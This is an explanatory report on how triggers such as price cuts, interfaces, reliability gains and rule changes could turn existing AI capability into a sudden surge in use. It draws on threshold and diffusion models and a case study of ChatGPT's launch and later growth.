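# What could suddenly turn unused AI capability into widespread use

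## What is unused AI capability, and what counts as a trigger?

Latent capability, also called capability overhang, is the work that existing artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do but that people and organisations do not yet use them for. These systems are mostly large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text and used in products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They can write software, analyse data and carry out multi-step tasks, but OpenAI's *The EU's AI Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that most users stick to much simpler requests.

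Since the capability already exists, use could rise a long way without further progress in the models. A trigger is a change that causes a surge in use by removing a barrier, without a large advance in the underlying model. A surge is a rise in use over days to months that is much faster than the previous trend.

"Overhang" used to have a slightly different meaning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in March 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a capability overhang because nobody, including OpenAI, knew at its release how much it could do (the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the passage on his weblog). Developers did discover some abilities late. Matuschak, in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes Dario Amodei, formerly head of research at OpenAI, on how the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript.

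By January 2026 OpenAI was using the term "capability overhang" for abilities that it advertises and many customers ignore. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, compares capability with the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. The two definitions give different results when someone uses AI all day but gains little. A surge in use closes the first gap but may not narrow the second.

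### Capability, availability, use and effect

People often confuse four claims about an AI system: that it can do a job in a test, that customers can get it, that they use it, and that their use changes output or jobs. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly distinguishes invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process through which adoption rises). In an example from the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's widespread adoption by law firms is diffusion.

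Test results can overstate how much unused capability exists. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people sitting the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam rewards recall of memorised material and leaves out much of what lawyers do. They also describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the hospital-software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The tool lacked the capability its validation suggested, so no trigger could have brought that capability into use.

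Availability predicts use just as poorly. OpenAI found that among paying ChatGPT Enterprise customers who are active each month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used the reasoning feature and 12% had never used search. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of the same product, found that firms with identical access start using it at different times, and that their workers differ in how intensively they use it. The earliest adopters among American listed companies were larger and more highly valued than average.

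In a March 2026 study of AI's effects on the labour market, Anthropic measured the gap between feasible and actual use. The researchers started with earlier ratings that scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. They then looked for the same tasks in records of how people use Claude at work, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. In computer and mathematical occupations, the feasible share of tasks was 94%, and the share covered by actual use was 33%. Authorising drug refills, for instance, was rated fully feasible but never appeared in the records. The comparison is rough because it misses work done with rival products and the ratings date from early 2023, when models could do far less.

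Effects on jobs are even harder to find. The same study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find that people aged 22 to 25 were entering exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant.

### Why a better model is not a trigger by itself

An ordinary model release adds to what AI can do. If nothing else changes, it also adds to unused capability. For example, a hospital that lacks permission to use the old model can't use the new one either.

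Better AI can even widen the gap. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) works this out in a theoretical model. Let $a$ be the extent of AI adoption across cases, $q$ the capability of the AI, $U(a,q)$ the benefit to patients and $s(q)$ the provider's financial gain or loss per case. A policymaker who gives patients' benefit a weight of $\lambda$ chooses $a$ to maximise $\lambda U(a,q) + a\,s(q)$. The best choice satisfies

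$$U_a = -\frac{s(q)}{\lambda},$$

where $U_a$ is the value to patients of extending AI to one more case. If providers earn fees for reviewing cases, a good enough system costs them more in lost fees than it saves, and $s(q)$ turns negative. Each further improvement makes the loss larger, so $U_a$ grows: more and more benefit sits just beyond the point where adoption stops. The result depends on how providers earn their money, and a change in payment rules could reverse it with no change in the AI.

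A new model's release can still include a trigger, such as a much lower price or a new interface. Reliability is harder to classify because it usually improves through better models. A gain in reliability counts as a trigger when a modest improvement is enough to make checking the system's work take less effort than doing the work by hand.

### Six barriers and what could remove them

| Barrier | Possible trigger | How use would rise |
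|---|---|---|
| Access and know-how | A new interface, or default placement in common software (bundling) | People need no special skill and install nothing |
| Missing tools | A scaffold: software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act | The model becomes an AI agent, able to work through a task in many steps |
| Cost | A price collapse | Tasks worth less than the old price of inference (running the model) become worth doing |
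| Unreliability | A gain in reliability | Users can hand over work without checking every line |
| Permission | A crisis or a change of rules | A regulator or employer allows what it used to forbid |
| Waiting for others | A rival's adoption (competitive forcing) | Firms adopt for fear of losing ground, whatever their own expected return |

These barriers vary a lot by sector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release, while health-care systems that matched human diagnosticians in research often needed another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of workers worldwide, often lack the expertise and computing infrastructure and cannot afford integration.

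One important barrier, the need for organisations to change how they work, has no obvious trigger. Gary Rivlin, in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in 2026, gives the example of an insurer handling a minor car accident. The usual approach is to use AI to speed up the paperwork while keeping every layer of review. The insurer would gain more by letting the AI assess the customer's photographs, approve the claim and start the payment, but that means redesigning the process and upsetting the people who run it. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) also names organisational readiness and implementation as the main constraints on firms, ahead of models or tools. OpenAI has an interest in that explanation because it puts the fault with the customer, but independent observers such as Narayanan and Kapoor agree that organisations change slowly.

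A project may also have to overcome several barriers in turn. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) models a corporate AI project as passing through six stages, from choosing a model to realising value, with some projects lost at each. Costa works for an IT-services company and offers the stages as a conceptual scheme, without measured rates. If, for illustration, 60% of projects cleared each stage, fewer than 5% would clear all six, and removing one stage entirely would raise that only to about 8%. On this logic, a single trigger should produce the biggest surge in use where the other barriers are already low, which means among individuals more than large firms and in informal use more than regulated use.

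### When a rise in use counts as abrupt

A workable test for a trigger is whether use departs from its earlier trend within days to months. Fast growth alone is not enough. If use of a product has doubled every six months for three years, another doubling in the next six months continues that trend, however large the numbers have become.

New products complicate the test because they have no earlier trend. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites as evidence of fast diffusion. OpenAI said that use of its coding tool Codex in India grew fourfold within two weeks of a February 2026 launch, according to *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap*, but a fourfold rise from a small base may mean little. The fair comparison is with the trend for the whole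 category, such as all use of AI for coding, since users may have switched from another tool. A sudden rise in use counts as a surge even if it doesn't last.

### Yardsticks of use

The answer also depends on what one counts. The most quoted measure is active users, the people who opened a product in a given week or month. ChatGPT had more than 800 million a week by January 2026. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who delegates a day's work, so the measure doesn't show depth of use, or whether the use is for work. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that work and non-work messages to ChatGPT were about equal in number in June 2024, and that by July 2025 roughly 73% of messages were probably unrelated to work. The number of work messages still more than tripled over that time.

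Tokens, the short units of text by which companies meter and bill model use, capture volume better. But token use can grow quickly without any increase in the work done, because a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens on the same question. *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI* (Harvey, 2025) cites OpenAI figures in which business customers' weekly messages grew eightfold in a year, while roughly the same customers' use of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates on its way to an answer, grew 320-fold.

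Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's sales times twelve. It shows that customers thought the service worth paying for, but it misses free use. It can also fall while use grows. If the price drops by 80% and the quantity sold triples, revenue falls by 40%.

The share of firms using AI comes closer to measuring use across the economy, but it depends heavily on who runs the survey and how. Official European and OECD figures are lower than those from business surveys, which *The Agentic Economy* (2026) attributes to differences in populations and definitions. Surveys of firms are also a poor measure of how extensively each firm uses AI, because a firm where one department is experimenting can count the same as one that has rebuilt its operations.

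The share of work hours that people spend using AI directly measures how intensively they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Those figures are two years old and predate the wide use of agents. This measure also undercounts the use of agents, because an agent that works overnight takes up almost none of anyone's working day.

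### The size of the gap in January 2026

OpenAI's estimate counts reasoning tokens and covers only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all have the same tools. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, the leading countries used three times as many per person as the lagging ones. OpenAI calls these estimates conservative because they leave out its most expensive plan and capabilities available only to software developers.

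These figures still compare users with one another, using the heaviest users as a proxy for what the technology can do. Some of the sevenfold gap must reflect people whose work gives them no reason to ask harder questions. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats reasoning tokens as a sign of productivity and would be the main beneficiary of greater use. OpenAI also warned that the overhang might widen as some countries pulled ahead. Its *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* has since found that countries with low adoption were gradually catching up in the second quarter of 2026, at least in users per head.

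### Why abruptness matters

The same final level of use can be easy or hard to live with depending on how quickly it arrives. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models the share of automatable tasks that firms actually automate as a logistic, or S-shaped, curve,

$$d(t) = \frac{\bar d}{1+e^{-\kappa (t-t_0)}},$$

with a ceiling $\bar d$, a midpoint $t_0$ and a speed $\kappa$. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about $4.4/\kappa$. With a $\kappa$ of 0.3 a year that is nearly fifteen years, long enough for workers to retrain and for legislatures to act. With a $\kappa$ of 3 it is about eighteen months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic effects to take decades, while others think highly capable systems could clear the barriers to their own use. Governments have to plan without knowing who is right, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that rules written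 for rapid deployment may come too early and rules that assume slow deployment may prove too weak.

The speed of adoption also affects which faults people find in time. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023, the developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and the system behaved erratically in long ones. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 uses. A pilot of 1,000 uses has about a one-in-ten chance of revealing it. At 100 million uses a day, the same fault occurs about 10,000 times a day across the organisations that switched the product on that month. Gradual adoption would have exposed it at some intermediate scale, when it was still easy to fix.

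## How can a small change produce a large jump in adoption?

Halving the price of an AI service might bring in almost nobody or half the market, depending largely on people's adoption thresholds. A person's threshold is the price, level of reliability or number of other adopters at which they start to use the service. The same change can have very different effects on two groups with the same average threshold.

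### Cost thresholds

Suppose each potential user has a personal limit and adopts when the cost falls below it. Cost here includes the price, the time it takes to learn the tool and the effort of checking its work. Limits can't be negative, and some people's are many times higher than others', so a convenient assumption is that they follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If the median limit is $m$ and the logarithms have a standard deviation, or spread, of $s$, the share of people who adopt at cost $c$ is

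$$A(c)=\Phi\left(\frac{\ln m-\ln c}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If the cost falls from twice the median limit to the median, the jump in adoption depends on how widely people's limits vary. With a spread of 0.3, about two thirds of people have limits between 0.74 and 1.35 times the median, and adoption rises from about 1% to 50%. With a spread of 1.5, about two thirds have limits between about a fifth of the median and four and a half times it, and adoption rises from about 32% to 50%.

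| Cost, as a multiple of the median limit | Adoption with a spread of 0.3 | Adoption with a spread of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 0.001% | 18% |
| 2 | 1% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 68% |

When users' price limits are close together, a price cut from four times the median limit to twice the median barely increases adoption. An observer might then conclude that demand doesn't respond to price, even though a further cut would increase adoption sharply.

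How sudden the jump is also depends on how fast the cost falls. With the wider spread, raising adoption from 1% to 50% would take a 32-fold fall in cost. Adoption would surge if that fall took two months, but would look like ordinary growth if it took ten years.

Nobody observes these limits in advance, so the calculation is more useful for explaining jumps than for predicting them. The limits are probably most similar among users with the same alternative, such as firms that pay similar rates for outsourced bookkeeping. They are likely to vary much more among individuals who have different incomes and want AI for different purposes.

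### One organisation, one task

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, apply similar logic to a single organisation deciding whether a person or an AI system should do a task. In their theoretical model, the organisation chooses AI when

$$C_{AI}+\lambda R_{AI}<C_H+\lambda R_H,$$

where $C$ is the cost of each option, $R$ its risk and $\lambda$ the weight that the organisation gives to risk. Suppose an employee costs \$40 per case plus a \$2 charge for risk, and an AI system costs \$10 plus a \$35 charge. The employee is cheaper by \$3. If better auditing then cuts the AI's risk charge to \$31, AI becomes cheaper by \$1 and the whole task moves to it.

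Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that this all-or-nothing switch follows from assuming linear costs and no other constraints. With different cost curves or limits on capacity, the organisation might switch gradually. They also assume that extra capability raises the cost of AI no faster than extra skill raises the cost of employees. The model describes the cheapest choice under those assumptions and doesn't predict what firms will do.

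They suggest that switching points like this explain why organisations go through sudden waves of automation. But a company with hundreds of tasks, each with its own switching point, would change gradually unless many of those points were close together. A rule that covers many tasks could make them switch together. If AI is cheaper but the law requires people to do half of some kind of work, a cost-minimising firm in the model has people do exactly half. Lowering the requirement to 20% would move another 30% of the work to AI at once.

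### Granovetter's crowd

People may also wait for others to adopt first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) sets out the classic model of this, using the example of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would follow.

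If $F(x)$ is the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and $r(t)$ is the share who have joined by time $t$, then

$$r(t+1)=F[r(t)].$$

The process stops where $F(r)=r$. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25 people and varied the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose gradually to around six as the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100 just above that value.

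The jump in Granovetter's crowd came from more variety in people's thresholds, whereas the jump in the cost model came from people having similar limits. A price cut reaches everyone directly, so people with similar price limits adopt together. In the crowd, anyone with a threshold above zero waits for others to act first, so a riot needs a few people who will start and others who will follow, with no large gaps between their thresholds.

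The two models also differ in whether a temporary change can have a lasting effect. In the cost model, users leave if the price goes back up. In Granovetter's equation, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, fewer than 1% of people join on their own. If a temporary push brings in 15%, nearly everyone follows, and they stay after the push ends. A free trial could work like this if people mainly wanted to see colleagues using the product first.

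Such cascades can be fragile. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spaced thresholds. About half of these crowds would end with one rioter or none, because they happened to lack an instigator or a first follower. Two industries with the same attitudes to AI could differ by chance in the same way. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) later found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to these gaps. In the stalled crowd, for instance, the riot would spread if one of the people with a threshold of two joined early on impulse.

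### Cascades started by a few firms

A firm may care more about whether adopters are doing well than about how many there are. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulated 1,000 firms, each of which could observe a few others, and compared three adoption rules. Under the first, every firm had a fixed chance of adopting in each period. Under the second, a firm adopted once enough of the firms it observed had adopted. The third worked like the second but counted only observed firms that were outperforming it.

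Almirall and colleagues counted a run as a cascade if at least half the firms adopted and the rise was too fast to be slow accumulation. Cascades occurred in 99% of runs when firms copied successful firms, and in none under the other rules. When firms had a fixed chance of adopting, use reached about 50%, but going from 10% to 50% took 83 periods, compared with 19 when firms copied successful ones. Simple copying, in which a firm adopts once enough of the firms it observes have, failed partly because the average firm needed 70% of those firms to have adopted, and only 1% had at the start.

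Another experiment kept the average threshold the same but made 5% of firms unusually willing to adopt and the rest slightly less willing. This raised the probability of a cascade from 20% to 86%. But in some comparisons that required equal overall changes to firms' thresholds, making every firm a little more willing worked better than concentrating the change on a few. The position of early adopters in the network also mattered. In one type of network, a cascade started in 47% of runs when early adopters were placed at random, 86% when they were well connected, and 16% when they were clustered in a single community.

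These results depend on a very large reward for adopting: adopters earned an average return of 150% per period, against 15% for other firms. When Almirall and colleagues cut that advantage from tenfold to between 1.5 and 2 times, the cascades disappeared. They justify the large advantage partly by the growth rates that digital start-ups aim for, but an established firm that buys the same technology may gain far less. They also set the simulation close to the point where cascades begin, to make differences visible. Because they did not calibrate it to any real industry, the simulation shows that a few firms could start a cascade but not how often this would happen.

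Adoption can also lead to more adoption even when firms don't copy each other. Banerjee and Singh point out that as more customers use a model, each bears a smaller share of the cost of training it. In the stress test from *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, replacing workers reduces consumer spending, which lowers profits and pushes other firms to automate. Either effect could move firms closer to their adoption thresholds.

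### Why ordinary diffusion is smooth

Imitation doesn't have to produce a jump. Frank Bass proposed the standard equation for the spread of a new product in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products. If $F$ is now the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F).$$

The parameter $p$, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people buy without regard to earlier buyers, for example because of advertising. The parameter $q$, the coefficient of imitation, measures the influence of earlier buyers. When $q$ is larger than $p$, purchases speed up as more people own the product and slow down as fewer are left to buy it. The result is an S-curve, with the fastest growth at

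$$t^*=\frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q}.$$

With a $p$ of 0.01 and a $q$ of 0.4 per year, growth peaks after nine years, at about 10% of the market per year. The curve is smooth because the rate of buying depends on how many people have already bought, and that number changes continuously. Unlike Granovetter's crowd, the model has no gaps between individual thresholds.

An outside shock changes the parameters or the size of the market. Doubling $p$ in this example would bring the peak forward by about two years. If the number of potential buyers doubled after half the original market had bought, the rate of buying would immediately rise by more than 50%, so total adoption would grow faster but wouldn't jump.

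*Diffusion of New Products* reports that adoption has followed an S-curve across many products and countries, so a steep rise in AI use might be only the middle of one. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports that a Bass curve's estimates become stable only after both the takeoff and the slowdown have appeared in the data, so fitting one early can't settle the question.

The basic model also counts only first purchases, so it leaves out people who stop using AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which growth in one technology expands the market for related ones, while investors respond to demand. When investment or the spillover between technologies is too strong, the model produces irregular booms and busts. A sharp rise in adoption could therefore overshoot and reverse.

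### Waiting for better models

Firms may also delay because they expect AI to improve. Suppose a system costs \$100,000 to install and will earn \$120,000 over its life, while next year's version will cost the same and earn \$180,000. If the firm can install only one, it may be better off waiting, even though installing today would be profitable. Economists call the opportunity to decide later a real option, which the firm gives up by installing now.

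*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses this choice in a theoretical model with two dates. A firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If it deploys, it pays a cost it can't recover, and its system gains only a fraction $\rho$ of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less and earns nothing immediately, but the firm learns how to use AI and can decide whether to deploy fully after seeing the next generation. If the firm waits, it pays nothing but doesn't learn how to use AI.

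Let $k$ be the firm's present ability to use AI, $d$ what it would learn by deploying now, and $P$ the probability that deploying later will pay. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now when

$$kP>\rho(k+d).$$

This is most likely when upgrades are difficult and $\rho$ is therefore low. In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, where $\rho$ is 0.2, a pilot is worth 0.117 units, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the next generation is expected to be a third better still, the value of the pilot rises to 0.726 and that of immediate deployment to only 0.016. Raising $\rho$ to 0.8 in the original case makes immediate deployment the best choice, with a value of 0.358.

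Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and these numbers are not estimates of real returns. The model includes only one firm, so it doesn't show that many firms would later commit together. They might, because they are watching the same technology. A new standard that made it easy to replace one AI model with another would raise $\rho$ for many of them at once, and those that had already run useful pilots would be more prepared to deploy. A slowdown in AI progress could also end the wait, but only for firms that already find today's systems worth buying. Fear of losing ground to a rival could end it sooner, although Tewari includes that only as a fixed cost of delay.

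Some indirect evidence suggests that firms are waiting. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms with more workers exposed to generative AI reduced investment after the launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. They attribute this partly to firms' option to wait. Lower investment could have other causes, and it doesn't show that these firms will eventually adopt AI in a rush.

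### When to expect a jump

A trigger is most likely to cause a jump in adoption when it removes the last barrier for many people at about the same time. Its effect also has to be large compared with the differences between their thresholds for adopting. A regulator's approval could do this for hospitals that have already tested a system and connected it to their records. If the hospitals still had to do that work, approval would start a gradual rollout. A gain in reliability could have a similarly wide effect where many users had been doing the same kind of checking, particularly in long tasks where errors build up.

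If firms are waiting for others to adopt AI first, a much smaller trigger may be enough. A few firms have to be willing to go first, and the next most willing have to see that those firms benefited. They are less likely to see this when the benefits take years to appear or the early adopters keep them secret. Early adopters may also have little influence on other firms if they are a cluster of enthusiasts who mostly observe one another.

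A jump is unlikely when thresholds vary widely and the change is modest or takes years. It is also unlikely when most of the people affected have already adopted AI, although they may start to use it more heavily. If firms have to rebuild their systems for every new model, the prospect of a much better one next year could reduce adoption this year.

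## Was it the chat interface that made ChatGPT spread?

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022, and a million people used it within five days. The language model behind it was not new, but OpenAI had trained it further for conversation, given it a chat interface, and made it free to use. Because these changes arrived together, it is hard to tell how much the interface alone did to bring the model's unused capability into wide use.

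### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let developers send text to the model from their own software. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive recalls that GPT-3 interested Silicon Valley but not most of the world. He remembers copywriting services as the only real businesses anyone built on it. GPT-3 gained a million subscribed users within two years, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022).

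More than two years before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI also ran a web page called the Playground, where people with an API account could type text into a box and see how the model continued it. Altman says people loved talking to GPT-3 there, even though it was "terrible at chat".

GPT-3 was bad at chat because it had only learned to predict what text comes next. If someone typed a question, it might answer or add three more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Instruction tuning corrects this by training a model on requests paired with good responses. OpenAI released InstructGPT, a model tuned this way, in January 2022. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

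ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. OpenAI (2022) describes three further stages of training:

1. People wrote example conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue, and trained the model to imitate them.
2. People ranked several alternative responses to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses.
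3. OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, and repeated the process several times.

In the usual form of the second stage, if responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's rankings.

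OpenAI's launch post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506, then answered the question as a hypothetical. OpenAI chose the example, but it shows that ChatGPT was more than InstructGPT with a chat interface.

The people who built ChatGPT differ in emphasis on how much changed besides the interface. In interviews for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors, while Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, said the conversational data had a big positive effect. Both can be right, because the extra training mainly made it easier for ordinary people to use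 abilities the model already had. The training therefore fits the definition of a trigger, though the barrier it removed was partly inside the model.

### A launch its makers expected to be small

OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to attract few users. Most guesses in an internal poll were between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000.

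OpenAI had reasons to doubt that ChatGPT would catch on. It had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and drawn almost no interest. It had also shelved ChatGPT for a while to work on chatbots for particular professions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022 and made GPT-3.5 look so poor that he couldn't imagine people loving it. He saw the launch mainly as a way to test the infrastructure before GPT-4 arrived.

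### How many people came, and whether they stayed

The claim that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months is much less certain than the claim that it had a million in five days. It comes from the bank UBS, which used web-traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, with about 13 million visitors a day (Cyprus Mail, 2023). UBS also reported 123 million monthly unique visitors to the site (Wodecki, 2023, *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*). Some visitors may never have used ChatGPT, having seen only a sign-in page or a notice that the service was full.

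Other estimates from the same period are far lower. The Verge gives more than 30 million users after two months, and Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) estimated "5 million-plus" in early 2023. Even the lowest figure would be a surge, but it would invalidate the popular comparison with TikTok, which took about nine months to reach 100 million.

OpenAI's weekly user figures are a better guide to what happened next. Most of the figures below come from a series in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

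| Date | Weekly active users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |
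| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion |

The initial jump clearly lasted, despite a reported 10% fall in users in June 2023 that Digital Trends describes as brief. But the later growth is weak evidence about the original interface, because OpenAI kept improving the models and adding features such as search, voice and image generation. Growth also slowed and then picked up. The number of users rose by about 100 million between February and August 2026 and then by about 200 million in two months, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. By then OpenAI had redesigned ChatGPT and released a new flagship model, so the acceleration has no single obvious cause.

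### Interface, price, tuning or word of mouth?

The best way to test the interface explanation is to compare ChatGPT with systems that shared only some of its features. On 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback (VentureBeat, 2022). Developers welcomed it, but the general public hardly noticed. In August of that year, Meta had opened a free chat page in the United States for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on a model about as large as GPT-3.

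| System | How people reached it | Free? | Tuning | Early uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | API and Playground | Trial credit only | None at first | A million subscribed users within two years |
| BlenderBot 3 (August 2022) | Public chat page, United States only | Yes | Dialogue | No comparable surge |
| text-davinci-003 (28 November 2022) | API and Playground | Trial credit only | Human feedback on instructions | Mostly developers |
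| ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | Public chat page | Yes | Human feedback on dialogue | A million users in five days |

BlenderBot 3 suggests that the interface wasn't enough. It had a free chat page, but its answers were often dull or odd. Meta's Galactica, a model for scientific text, also had a free public demonstration in November 2022, but Meta withdrew it within days because it was making up research. Text-davinci-003 suggests that a well-tuned model wasn't enough either if people had to find it on a developer's site and pay for each request. These comparisons are imperfect because the systems also differed in quality, publicity and the countries where they were available. Still, they suggest that the chat page was necessary but would have failed with the 2020 model behind it.

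Developers could have built a similar product earlier, since the model had been in the API for most of a year. Altman had expected one of them to do so and urged them to try. Their failure doesn't necessarily mean that nobody saw the demand, because OpenAI's own rules had long barred developers from many uses of chatbots. Part of what changed in November 2022 was what OpenAI allowed.

Free access must have mattered for the scale of the surge. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) reports just over 100 million paying customers among more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so even now only about one user in twelve pays. A \$20 monthly fee from the first day would have kept most people from trying ChatGPT. OpenAI could afford to charge nothing partly because of its investors. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Altman put the computing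 cost of a chat at "single-digit cents".

Press attention can't explain how the surge began. OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a brief thread from Altman on Twitter, and users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours. The heavy coverage came in response to that demand and probably brought in many of the people who arrived over the following weeks.

Word of mouth looks more important than the chat interface. The strongest evidence is that most people who tried ChatGPT before the launch were lukewarm about it, even though they had the same chat page and nearly the same model as the public. OpenAI paid about 200 testers to use it. Kahn reports that early testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. Among some 50 friends and relatives of the team, about 10% used it every day, although two used it for most of their waking hours.

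After the launch, users could see what other people were doing with ChatGPT. In the first 24 hours, people asked it to debug code, devise a cookie recipe and write a scene for Seinfeld, and posted the results. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. These showed what the product could do and how to use it, information the testers had lacked. This resembles the cascade in Granovetter's model, in which a few enthusiasts' activity persuades the next most willing people to join. The chat format also helped, because a question and its answer fit in a single picture that is easy to understand.

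That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. In early 2023, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the company didn't know what was driving the spread.

### The image generator of March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator. People used it to turn family photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and shared the results widely on social media. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week. Altman said ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour.

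The interface had barely changed before this surge, so it is a poor example of an interface releasing unused capability. ChatGPT users had been able to ask for pictures in the same chat box since late 2023, when ChatGPT passed their requests to a separate model, DALL-E 3. The new version generated images with GPT-4o, the model that was already answering users' questions. It was much better at following detailed instructions, writing legible words in a picture and restyling a photograph while keeping the people recognisable. The Verge described the generator as vastly more powerful. The craze depended on the new capability, and the chat box let hundreds of millions of people try it at once.

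The surge is also much clearer in the number of images than in the number of users. Weekly users rose from 400 million in February to 500 million at the end of March, but they had already risen by 100 million in the two months before February, and the generator was available for only the last week of March. From then until July, weekly users grew by about 50 million a month, roughly the same pace as early in the year. People did keep making images. By November 2026 they were creating 1.5 billion a week, about twice as many as in the first week, while weekly users had grown by a factor of 2.4.

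### VisiCalc, Mosaic and the iPhone

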